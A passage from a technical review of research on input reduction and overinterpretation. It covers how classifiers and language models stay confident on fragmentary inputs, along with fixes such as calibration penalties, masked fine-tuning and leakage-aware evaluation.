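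The training also depends on removing words at random. Input reduction keeps the fragments on which a model repeats its own answer, and on training data that answer is usually the true label. If a model already associates "dancing" with contradiction, the examples it reduces to "dancing" will mostly be contradictions, and training on them with their true labels would strengthen the association. Random removal, by contrast, also reduces entailed and neutral hypotheses to "dancing". Hase and colleagues used fragments from real explanation methods in the last round of training, and the resulting models sometimes scored much like standard ones. They also note that the important words keep changing as the model learns, and that finding them could multiply the computation needed for training by up to a thousand.

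Finally, the right answer depends on whether the reader knows that words are missing. The figure of 0.60 applies to a reader who can see 16 gaps. If someone deletes those digits and leaves only the sequence "1", the majority is certainly 1. Input reduction deletes words without leaving gaps, so the model receives the same input whether "sleeping" is the remnant of a longer hypothesis or a complete one.

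### Fine-tuning larger models

Vafa and colleagues were mainly interested in models that write text one word at a time. For each word, they wanted to find a rationale, the smallest set of earlier words from which the model would still predict it. Their search starts with almost nothing and adds whichever word most raises the probability of the prediction, whereas input reduction starts with the full text and removes words.

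This requires sensible predictions from a few scattered words, which GPT-2 did not give. When the only visible word was "the", placed anywhere except at the start of the text, GPT-2's top prediction for the next word was another "the". The correct prediction would average over everything the hidden words might have been. For a missing second word, with $f$ as the model's probabilities, this is

$$p(y_3 \mid y_1) = \sum_{k} f(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2 = k)\, f(y_2 = k \mid y_1)$$

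This sum has too many terms to compute when many words are missing. The researchers therefore trained the model to predict the true next word from random subsets of the earlier ones. A model that did this perfectly would give the correct probabilities. Choosing subsets by tossing a coin for each token would nearly always keep about half of GPT-2's 1,024 tokens, and the chance of keeping fewer than ten would be below $10^{-284}$. So the researchers drew a length at random and then a subset of that length. They did this half of the time and showed the model the full text the other half.

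Fine-tuning the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 took 15 hours on one graphics processor and stopped it from repeating "the". Its perplexity on unseen text fell from 18.3 to 17.1, though Vafa and colleagues attributed the improvement to the test text resembling the fine-tuning data. A translation model fine-tuned in a similar way translated as well as before.

The average rationale had 7.1 tokens with fine-tuning and 13.1 without it on prompts that contain an irrelevant sentence, such as one that mentions a flight to Japan and, after the irrelevant sentence, calls for the name of the capital. The share of rationales with no words from the irrelevant sentence rose from 30% to 43%. Shorter remnants were an improvement here, whereas Feng and colleagues had counted longer ones as an improvement. The length of a remnant can't be judged without knowing how the model was trained, because a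 model needs fewer words to reach its answer if it handles fragments well, and more if it was trained to make low-confidence predictions on them.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, applied the idea to RoBERTa classifiers. They left half of each batch unmasked. For each example in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and replaced that share of its tokens with the mask token, keeping the label. They report no loss of accuracy on unmasked text across 16 datasets, but training took about twice as many passes through the data. On two synthetic datasets, some runs also failed to train stably, up to three out of five.

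Their test with every token masked is the cleanest experimental support for the objection. The only information left is the length of the text, so a model should do at least as well as the baseline of always choosing the most common label. Ordinary RoBERTa models did worse than this baseline, giving answers that the label frequencies in their training data did not justify. The models trained on masked text reached the baseline.

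Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test to check whether masked text produced unusual activity inside the network. For models trained on masked text, they found nothing unusual except in a few cases where all the text was masked. The test can only detect unfamiliar inputs, so this result doesn't prove that the masked text was familiar to the models.

They could then compare methods for ranking words by importance. If a ranking is accurate, masking its top words should reduce the model's performance more than masking random words. On SST-2, where a score of zero means no better than random, ranking words by the effect of masking each one alone scored 51.6. Ranking them by the product of gradient and embedding scored −3.7. Input reduction relies on that product, which worked well in Feng and colleagues' recurrent models but may rank words poorly in transformers.

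### Enough words and used words

Even when fragments are familiar, the words that are enough for a prediction may not be the words the model used. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from De Cao and colleagues, in which a model decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. Searching for the shortest input that keeps the answer "more 8s" can return a single 8, for which the answer is correct because there are no 1s. But De Cao and colleagues had evidence that their model counted all the 8s and 1s before deciding, so the single 8 badly misrepresents how it works.

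Hase and colleagues respond that the search did what it was designed to do, which was to find a small input that gets the same answer. Anyone who wants to find the words a model "used" has to define "used" and search for words that fit the definition. This is a fair defence of searching, but it concedes the point about input reduction. Input reduction looks only for words that are enough to get the same answer, and training the model on fragments would not change that.

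### Fragments that people send

Hase and colleagues' objection concerns explanations. It does not excuse confident answers to incomplete input, which people do send to models in use. They press enter too early, paste half a sentence or leave out the name that matters. If nobody has said which team a question is about and the system answers "Stanford University" with high confidence, the system is at fault, whether the cause is a learned shortcut or the random starting weights.

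However, the reply doesn't justify doubt about every fragment. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) notes that people can often work out what "telegraphic" text means, and it found that most language models did as well as before on four tasks after losing the least important 20% of their prompts. The fragment "Broncos practice where" still has a clear answer. Users need confidence that fits the remaining evidence, and this favours training towards the true label over training towards equal probabilities. But people don't drop words at random, so neither kind of training matches the fragments a deployed system would receive.

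Several conclusions from the earlier work hold up despite the objection. Researchers directly observed models answering reduced inputs with high confidence. Evidence from complete text also stands, such as Welbl and colleagues' entity swaps and the low scores on the Hard subset of SNLI.

Further evidence is needed to show that the words left in a reduced input are the ones the model relied on in the full text, or that a model processes full text better because its reduced inputs have become longer.

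### Removal tests on newer language models

The objection is stronger for some models than for others. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. It counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original SST-2 sentences. For the version trained to follow instructions, between 93% and 99.8% of texts with placeholder tokens were out-of-distribution. When words were deleted instead, the share ranged from 20% to 81%, depending on the method used to choose the words. For the version fine-tuned on SST-2, the share never exceeded 2.3%. Fine-tuning may have made these texts familiar, or it may have made the model's probabilities a worse measure of how ordinary a text is.

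One proposal is to replace words instead of removing them. A second language model rewrites the words that a method ranks as most important, starting with 10% of the text and going up to 50%, until the classifier changes its label. A better ranking requires fewer changes. On SST-2, the rewriter had to replace an average of 35.5% of the tokens when it followed a ranking based on erasing each word, and 44.6% when it followed a random one. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, similarly uses a language model to change one whole concept in a question, such as a person's gender or a symptom, while keeping the question realistic. In some cases, the tested models' answers depended on social biases that their explanations left out.

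Another approach corrects the model's output without changing the model. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study how removing parts of an input pushes predictions towards one label. In brain scans, for instance, blacking out irrelevant areas made a classifier favour "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. They fit a linear correction to the model's logits so that its predictions on inputs with parts removed match its predictions on the full inputs. They report that this often reduced the bias as well as retraining did, in tests that included medical questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, and they conclude that the bias is often superficial. Their measure compares only how often each label occurs overall, so errors on individual inputs can cancel out. The correction also needs the model's logits, which many commercial systems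 don't provide.

Many researchers still test explanations by deleting words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes this as a common method and uses it on a classifier of unsafe prompts. The probability of "unsafe" fell whenever the researchers removed the passages that the explanation cited, and it fell most when they removed all of them. We would expect this if the explanation were good, but deleting those passages also makes the prompts less natural, which could lower the probability too. A comparison with random deletions of the same length would help to separate the two effects.

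*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) comes closest to repeating input reduction on large models. It shortened prompts containing worked examples for as long as the output stayed the same, removing 65.3% of the characters on average. Prompts for the two models with at least 70 billion parameters shrank by 79% and 86%, compared with 52% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes this to redundancy in the prompts and treats the larger models' tolerance as a strength. Similar behaviour was considered a pathology in 2018 because people could no longer answer the shortened questions. Whether it is a strength or a pathology depends on whether the remaining text still determines the answer, which can't be established from an unchanged output alone.

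## Whether overconfidence is the cause: the re-examination of 2021 to 2023

Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence. They argued that a model has no good reason to be sure of its answer to a reduced input and should be trained to be unsure. But a fragment that means nothing to a person might still predict the label throughout a dataset, including the test set. A model that is confident about such a fragment has learned its data correctly, and the problem is in the data.

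### Images with 5% of their pixels

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020; presented at a conference in 2021) tested this possibility on image classifiers. It uses the backward search from Carter's 2018 work on sufficient input subsets, this time on pixels, and counts the last pixels masked as the most important. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers kept only the 5% of pixels masked last in each image (about 50) and blanked out the rest.

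The classifiers were almost as accurate on the selected 5% of each image's pixels as on the full image. One network, ResNet18, got 95.17% of the full test images right and 94.76% of the 5% versions, and it was slightly more confident on the 5% versions. With a random 5% of pixels instead, its accuracy was 10.08%, no better than guessing. Four people who looked at 100 of the selected versions averaged 19.2% accuracy.

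Carter and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch on the 5% versions of the training images, with their true labels. These networks classified 94.96% of the 5% test images correctly, while networks trained and tested on random pixels got 51.27%. They conclude that the selected pixels are "valid statistical signals" in the dataset, and they call a model's reliance on such signals overinterpretation.

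The study also checked whether calibration made a difference. Temperature scaling lowered ResNet18's expected calibration error from 2.49% to 1.00%, but the average smallest subset that kept the model's confidence at 99% grew only from 2.53% to 3.54% of the image, still far too little for a person to recognise anything. For VGG16, it grew from 2.18% to 8.26%, but the 8.26% average covers only 23 images because VGG16 rarely reached 99% confidence after scaling.

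Other results in the paper weaken the "valid signals" conclusion. Given the pixels selected with one ResNet18, a second ResNet18 trained from different starting weights classified only 25.8% of the images correctly. Yet new networks of any architecture could learn to classify the images from those pixels. ResNet20, a smaller network, reached 94.88% accuracy when trained on pixels that ResNet18 had selected, but only 92.52% when trained on full images. A twentieth of an image can't contain more information than the whole image, so the extra accuracy must come from the selection, which ResNet18 made with the full image available.

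On ImageNet, the larger collection of photographs, the selection mattered less. A network called Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy after training on a selected 10% of pixels and 64.5% after training on a random 10%, compared with 77.2% on full images. When an answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses, the random pixels did better than the selected ones (85.4% against 83.7%). A random tenth of a large photograph is still a coarse version of the whole photograph, so a network can reach high accuracy on it without using any hidden pattern.

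### Ensembles, input dropout and models of code

Carter and colleagues tested two remedies. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. Input dropout blanks out each pixel with a probability of 0.2, both in training and in use. The table shows the results for ResNet18 on ordinary images and on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary images (%) | Accuracy, corrupted images (%) |
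|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.17 | 75.08 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.07 | 77.00 |
| Input dropout | 94.15 | 80.35 |

Both remedies also made the sufficient subsets larger. The researchers consider this an improvement because people recognised more images when they saw more pixels (40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half). But the researchers did not test people on the new subsets. An ensemble's subsets would grow even if every network in it relied on meaningless pixels. A subset that is sufficient for one network is rarely sufficient for another, and the ensemble's subset has to work for several at once.

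The gain of about five points on corrupted images is better evidence for input dropout, because those images are complete and have a right answer. Some of that gain may arise because missing pixels resemble noise. Carter and colleagues describe both remedies as partial and no substitute for better training data.

In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for overinterpretation in models that work with computer code. One task was code search, where a model finds the code that matches a description. They masked 15%, 40% or 80% of the text. On Python searches, the model CodeBERT scored 0.86 without masking, 0.88 with 40% masked and 0.82 with 80% masked. In one example, the search for a sufficient subset reduced the query "Read a text file line by line" to the fragments "red" and "lin".

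The researchers report that heavy masking changed the scores by less than 10%, but some changed more. For DeepCS, an older search model, the share of queries with a correct result among the first five fell from 0.82 to 0.69. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers masked the test queries or only the training text. If they masked only the training text, the scores show that a model can learn from incomplete text, which BERT already does in pretraining.

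Their remedies were ensembles and whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word so no stray letters remain. With whole-word masking on a question-answering version of NLI, BERT scored 0.87, 0.92 and 0.89 at the three masking rates. Li and colleagues count this as mitigation because the remaining text is more readable. But the model still did well with 80% of the words hidden, which was the original symptom. The evidence that ensembles help is again that the subsets grew.

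### Three penalties on confidence

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi directly tested the 2018 diagnosis on text. They reasoned that if overconfidence causes the short reduced inputs, a model that isn't overconfident should need more words. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three fact-verification datasets, all with the labels "supported" and "refuted".

- COVIDFACT has 4,086 claims about the COVID-19 pandemic. Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021), in *COVID-Fact*, collected true claims and generated false ones automatically. A language model replaced the most important word of a true claim, so "a lower risk" might become "a higher risk".
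- FEVER has about 178,000 training claims and a third label, "not enough information".
- VITAMINC extends FEVER in the same way as the symmetric test set. Annotators edited the evidence to reverse the label, then wrote a new claim to go with the edited evidence.

They shortened only the claim and left the evidence whole. Their version of input reduction deletes tokens, starting with the one with the smallest gradient, without beam search. The claim "Aristotle tutored Alexander the Great." shrank to "otle tut", and the model's confidence that the evidence supported it fell from 0.998 to 0.991.

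To reduce overconfidence, they compared label smoothing, the confidence penalty and a combination of the two. They showed how these are related with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $b$ is from another, $a$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_k a_k \log \frac{a_k}{b_k}$$

It is zero when the two are the same, and it generally changes if $a$ and $b$ swap places. Let $p$ be the model's output, $u$ the uniform distribution over the $K$ labels and $L_{\text{CE}}$ the usual cross-entropy loss. Up to a scaling factor, label smoothing adds the cross-entropy between $u$ and $p$, with a weight $\beta$:

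$$L_{\text{LS}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta H(u, p) = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p) + \beta \log K$$

The confidence penalty subtracts the entropy of $p$, which amounts to adding the divergence in the opposite direction:

$$L_{\text{CP}} = L_{\text{CE}} - \beta H(p) = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, u) - \beta \log K$$

The $\log K$ terms are constants and don't affect training. Both methods therefore pull the output towards uniform, but they measure the distance differently. The combined loss adds both divergences, a sum known as the Jeffreys divergence:

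$$L_{J} = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, u)\bigr]$$

With two labels, the added terms (before multiplying by $\beta$) have these values:

| Model's confidence | Label smoothing, $\mathrm{KL}(u \,\Vert\, p)$ | Confidence penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, u)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 2.25 |
| 0.9999 | 3.91 | 0.69 | 4.60 |

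The label smoothing term keeps growing as the model approaches certainty, while the confidence penalty levels off at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi observed this during training on COVIDFACT. As the model became more confident, the entropy fell towards zero and the confidence penalty lost most of its effect.

They then applied all three terms to reduced claims. The cross-entropy loss still uses full claims, but the added term uses $\tilde{p}$, the model's output on a reduced claim. With the confidence penalty, this is the 2018 method. With label smoothing, it is the outlier exposure loss, where the reduced claims are the outliers.

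### Better calibration, shorter claims

The table gives the results on the three test sets. Length is the average number of tokens left in a claim after reduction, and ECE is a percentage. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi chose $\beta$ separately for each model on development data and did not report lengths for temperature scaling.

| Added term | COVIDFACT accuracy (%) | COVIDFACT ECE | COVIDFACT length | FEVER ECE | FEVER length | VITAMINC ECE | VITAMINC length |
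|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 15.2 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| None, with temperature scaling | 82.7 | 14.0 | | 2.0 | | 3.5 | |
| Label smoothing, full claims | 84.7 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Confidence penalty, full claims | 82.9 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Both, full claims | 84.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Label smoothing, reduced claims | 82.2 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
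| Confidence penalty, reduced claims | 82.2 | 13.5 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Both, reduced claims | 83.7 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Accuracy varied by no more than 0.3 points on FEVER and 0.2 on VITAMINC. The COVIDFACT test set has only 404 claims, so the standard error of its accuracy is about 1.9 points, and the differences there may be noise.

The three penalties on full claims improved calibration on every dataset, but the reduced claims never got longer. On COVIDFACT, the confidence penalty cut the ECE from 15.2% to 7.3%, while the average length of the reduced claims fell from 5.8 to 4.7 tokens. On FEVER and VITAMINC, most predictions had a confidence above 0.95, and the models were slightly underconfident in that range, but claims still shrank to a few tokens. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi conclude that overconfidence is not the only cause of the behaviour. This fits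 the earlier finding on MultiNLI that better-calibrated models keep their labels on nonsense.

Their conclusion holds for overconfidence on ordinary claims, which the ECE figures measure. But Feng and colleagues were concerned with overconfidence on fragments, which can be much greater. The researchers who re-examined the question also replaced each reduced claim with the same number of randomly chosen tokens. On these fragments, the standard FEVER model had an ECE of 27.8%, compared with 2.4% on full claims. The ECE on fragments was 34.5% for COVIDFACT and 23.4% for VITAMINC. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the models got only 57% to 64% of the fragments right, so they were almost certainly overconfident.

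The length of the reduced claims can't show whether a model is confident either, because a model can keep the same label while being almost completely unsure of it. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi do not report the regularised models' average confidence on reduced claims, but their results allow an estimate for the standard model. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence. On reduced FEVER claims, the standard model's accuracy was 96.2% and its ECE 6.3%, so its average confidence must have been at least 89.9%. The standard model is therefore clearly confident on its reduced claims, but we can't tell whether the regularised models are.

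The averages also hide large differences between labels. On development data, before any regularisation, the lengths were:

| Dataset and label | Tokens before reduction | Tokens after reduction |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDFACT, supported | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| COVIDFACT, refuted | 20.5 | 3.1 |
| FEVER, supported | 10.4 | 4.9 |
| FEVER, refuted | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| FEVER, not enough information | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| VITAMINC, supported | 10.7 | 2.6 |
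| VITAMINC, refuted | 10.7 | 1.9 |

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi write that supported claims need to keep more words than other claims, although supported and refuted claims shrank equally on FEVER. They suggest the difference comes from how people build these datasets. The builders usually start with true claims and alter them to make the others, and the alterations leave artifacts.

Each model may also have a default label for damaged text. "Not enough information" is a sensible answer when a claim consists of two stray tokens, so the shortest FEVER claims may not show a fault. On COVIDFACT, the default seems to be "refuted", perhaps because the refuted claims in the training data contain a word that a language model inserted. If models do have default labels, a training method could change the average length just by changing the default.

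### The cost of training on reduced claims

Training on reduced claims made the reduced claims longer in all nine comparisons with the standard model. With the 2018 method, their average length rose from 4.1 tokens to 6.8 on FEVER and from 2.4 to 4.2 on VITAMINC. The original result therefore also holds for a pretrained transformer and a new task, though the increase on COVIDFACT was small (5.8 to 6.2).

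According to the paper's abstract, the method "comes with the cost of miscalibration". This is true compared with applying the same penalty to full claims. Applying the confidence penalty to reduced claims instead of full ones raised the ECE from 7.3% to 13.5% on COVIDFACT, from 1.5% to 2.1% on FEVER and from 2.6% to 4.1% on VITAMINC. The one exception was label smoothing on COVIDFACT, where the ECE fell from 9.8% to 7.4%.

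Compared with standard training without a penalty, however, training on reduced claims lowered ECE on COVIDFACT and FEVER, whichever penalty term the researchers used, and raised it by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on VITAMINC. Adding reduced claims to ordinary fine-tuning should therefore leave calibration about the same or slightly better.

The increase happens because the penalty no longer acts on full claims. An obvious remedy is to apply one penalty to full claims and another to reduced ones, but Kruengkrai and Yamagishi don't report such a model. They did try temperature scaling after training with the 2018 method, and the scaling lowered the ECE on COVIDFACT from 13.5% to 12.4%.

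### Whether the decisive word survives

Feng and colleagues treated longer reduced inputs as more meaningful and checked this with crowd workers. COVIDFACT makes this easier to check because each false claim differs from a true one in a single word. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi counted how often this decisive word remained after reduction in claims that a model had labelled correctly.

The last column below is a rough benchmark that the paper does not include. It estimates how often the word would survive if the same number of tokens were chosen at random from a 20-token claim, assuming the word is a single token.

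| Added term | Average length | Decisive word kept (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 49.5 | 29 |
| Label smoothing, full claims | 5.2 | 40.8 | 26 |
| Confidence penalty, full claims | 4.7 | 38.0 | 24 |
| Both, full claims | 5.2 | 44.2 | 26 |
| Label smoothing, reduced claims | 6.1 | 44.7 | 31 |
| Confidence penalty, reduced claims | 6.2 | 60.1 | 31 |
| Both, reduced claims | 7.2 | 36.5 | 36 |

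The length of a reduced claim is a poor guide to how meaningful it is. The combined term on reduced claims left the longest claims, but these contained the decisive word least often, about as often as they would after random deletion. The 2018 method left claims a full token shorter than those but kept the decisive word in 60.1% of cases, 10.6 points more than the standard model. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so this difference is probably not due to chance.

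The 2018 method produces reduced claims that make more sense than those of any alternative in the table. For example, "Pre-term persistence of igg antibodies in sars-cov infected healthcare workers" is a false version of a claim about long-term persistence. It shrank to "term ars" after training with the confidence penalty on full claims, and to "Pre - term persistence infected" with the 2018 method.

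But it doesn't follow that the model makes better use of the decisive word in full claims. If it did, we would expect higher accuracy on COVIDFACT, where that word separates true claims from false ones, but accuracy was 82.2% with the 2018 method and 82.7% without it. A model could also learn to reject odd phrases such as "pre-term persistence", or "single-brain omics", which replaced "single-cell omics" in another false claim, without comparing them with the evidence.

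### What the selection gives away

In the last experiment, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi followed Carter and colleagues in testing whether reduced claims contain valid patterns. They reduced the claims in the training and test sets, kept the true labels, and trained a new model on the reduced claims. As a control, they trained another model on random tokens from each claim, using as many tokens as the reduced version had.

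| Trained on | Tested on | COVIDFACT (%) | FEVER (%) | VITAMINC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full claims | Full claims | 82.7 | 96.2 | 94.2 |
| Full claims | Reduced claims | 82.7 | 96.2 | 94.1 |
| Full claims | Random tokens | 56.9 | 64.3 | 62.4 |
| Reduced claims | Reduced claims | 81.4 | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Random tokens | Random tokens | 74.8 | 79.4 | 72.2 |

The second row shows nothing new, because input reduction keeps the model's label and therefore its accuracy. The most important result is in the fourth row, where models trained on reduced claims scored only 1.3 to 3.5 points lower than models trained on full claims, and much higher than models trained on random tokens. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi conclude that reduced claims contain valid statistical patterns that people can't see.

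One difficulty is that the model still saw the complete evidence. The fragment "otle tut" looks like nonsense alone, but the evidence for that claim says that Aristotle tutored Alexander the Great. A model that matches "otle" to "Aristotle" and "tut" to "tutored" is using the evidence, if crudely. Testing the fragments without the evidence would have distinguished this kind of matching from reliance on artifacts in the claims.

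The other difficulty, which ResNet20's results showed, is that a trained model chose the surviving tokens, and its choice can reveal the label. Suppose every claim contains both "is" and "the", so neither word predicts the label. Suppose also that, because of its starting weights, the model happens to predict "refuted" when given only "is" and "supported" when given only "the". Reduction can never shorten a claim that the model labels "supported" to "is" alone, because that would change the label. A new model trained on the fragments would learn that "is" alone always goes with the first model's "refuted" label, although the word predicted nothing in the original claims.

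The first model can recover its own label from every fragment, because reduction keeps only fragments that allow this. On FEVER, that label is right 96.2% of the time. The new model's 94.1% shows that another RoBERTa can learn to predict labels from these fragments, but not that the patterns were in the data before the first model was used to select the fragments.

A new model could also often predict the label from length alone, because supported COVIDFACT claims kept about 12 tokens and refuted ones about three. The random control keeps these lengths, which may partly explain why it reached 74.8%. The control therefore accounts for clues from length but not from word choice.

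Researchers who evaluate explanations of image classifiers had already described this kind of leak. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object's pixels. If someone removes those pixels and trains a new classifier on the rest of the image, the new classifier can still determine the object's side from where the pixels are missing.

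They express this with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ that records which pixels were removed, and the altered image $x'$,

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left-hand side is what a retrained classifier can learn from the altered image. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure, and the second is the information in the mask alone. The third term can offset the second, but it is zero if the mask can be read off the altered image, for instance when all the removed pixels have the same special colour. Carter and colleagues set removed pixels to a single value, so their test comes close to this case.

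The leak can be extreme when a model learns to make the selection. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, on noise-free data, such a selector can encode the answer by choosing a single feature. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) used artificial tasks with known logical rules and found that retrained models scored well above what the remaining inputs could justify.

The leak is limited when the selection depends on the model's prediction and not on the true label, as in input reduction. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that such a selection can't, on average, make the true label easier to predict than it is from the full input. The result holds for an ideal predictor, so it doesn't contradict ResNet20's higher score on selected pixels.

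They also prove that the selection can make the predicted label look too likely for particular inputs. Their example is a hospital note that contains "denies chest pain". Without the word "denies", a patient whose true chance of readmission is 55% might appear to have an 80% chance.

A fairer test would train the new model on randomly chosen tokens and then test it on reduced claims. The new model could learn how fragments relate to labels, but not how the first model selects tokens. Jethani and colleagues evaluate explanations of medical predictions in this way. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi trained and tested models on random tokens but did not test those models on reduced claims. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) instead changes how features are selected. Its method chooses them in rounds, and each choice depends only on the values of features already chosen,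 so the selection can't reveal anything about the features not chosen.

The 2018 transfer test provides some of the missing evidence for SNLI. The second model had not been trained on the first model's selections, but it usually gave the reduced hypotheses the same label. On CIFAR-10, the second ResNet18 got most of the 5% images wrong. The SNLI fragments therefore seem to reflect patterns in the data much more than the CIFAR-10 fragments do. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's accuracy figures and random control cannot show whether the fact-verification fragments are more like those from SNLI or those from CIFAR-10.

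## Language models that answer incomplete questions, 2024 to 2026

The classifiers in the earlier experiments had to choose one of a few labels, even when the input was only the word "dancing". A large language model writes its answer in words, so it can reply that the question is incomplete. Researchers have used two tests of whether models do this. One shows the answer options without the question, and the other presents a problem without a fact needed to determine its answer.

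### Answering from the options alone

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open language models on multiple-choice questions, showing them the options but not the questions. The datasets were ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a passage). Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B had the largest gain, 33 points on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5% right.

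HellaSwag probably has the familiar kind of artifacts, since people wrote the right continuations and a model wrote the wrong ones. T5, a smaller model, reached 72.1% on HellaSwag when trained on the options alone. With the same training on ARC, T5 scored close to the baseline, so LLaMA-2's success on ARC seems to come from pretraining rather than from patterns in the ARC data.

A model that answers incomplete multiple-choice questions correctly could have memorised the test. To check for this, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but left the options blank, removed them, or made all four identical. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well, and none did. But this check would not detect a model that had memorised the wording of the correct option.

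The models may also infer the missing question from the answer options. In one ARC item, the options are "carbon deposits", "volcanic materials", "strike-slip faults" and "bowl-shaped craters". When asked to write a question for these options, LLaMA-2 wrote "Which of these is a possible result of an asteroid impact on Earth?" and then chose the craters. The real question was about finding places where meteoroids had hit the ground.

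In a sample of 100 such attempts, 28 of LLaMA-2's questions had the same meaning as the original, 57 were different but answerable, and 15 were unanswerable. A person who answered the 57 different questions would have picked the right option 29.3% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the 28 matches, which alone would put accuracy a little above chance.

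### Sound inference or shortcut

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test on twelve newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered both with and without first writing out its reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and dataset when the models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC from the options alone.

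The researchers then sorted 180 written traces by strategy. In some, the model used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in 83% of cases where the answer was right and 9% where it was wrong. Traces with shallow cues were less likely to end in a right answer on ARC.

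This is a good argument that answering from the options can be sound inference. A student who knows that three statements are false can choose the fourth without reading the question, using knowledge the exam is meant to test. The traces are only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer, although they passed some checks. For instance, when the researchers duplicated the right option or made it false, the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

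The prompt is another reason not to treat these answers as overconfidence. In it, the researchers told the models that the question was missing and that they should use "any strategy necessary", which amounts to asking for a best guess. With a standard exam prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on ARC fell from 53.5% to 49.1%, and the researchers attribute such drops mainly to models declining to answer. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option lowered accuracy in 17 of the 24 reported comparisons, but never by more than five points.

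Some items are still faulty. One asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle. The shortcut can also affect answers to full questions. On Super GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered without reasoning. Reasoning widened the gap, which suggests that the models used the question more when they reasoned.

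### Problems with a missing premise

Removing a premise from a mathematics problem gives a clearer test than input reduction, because the researcher can check that no single answer remains, which input reduction does not guarantee. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a missing-premise problem as one that has exactly one valid answer with the premise but not without it.

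The researchers built four sets of problems meant to be unanswerable. The simplest has formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?". Another swaps questions between word problems, so that a story about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. The other two delete a number or condition from problems in GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition mathematics). People checked the problems for any that could still be solved.

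The table shows how often some of the models declined to answer or asked for the missing information, and how long their GSM8K responses were. Reasoning models are those trained to write long chains of steps before they answer.

| Model | Reasoning model | Declined, formulas (%) | Declined, GSM8K (%) | Tokens, premise missing | Tokens, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 70.0 | 46.9 | 202 | 212 |
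| Gemini 1.5 | No | 20.0 | 54.5 | 103 | 156 |
| Gemma-2-27B | No | 85.7 | 53.8 | 131 | 148 |
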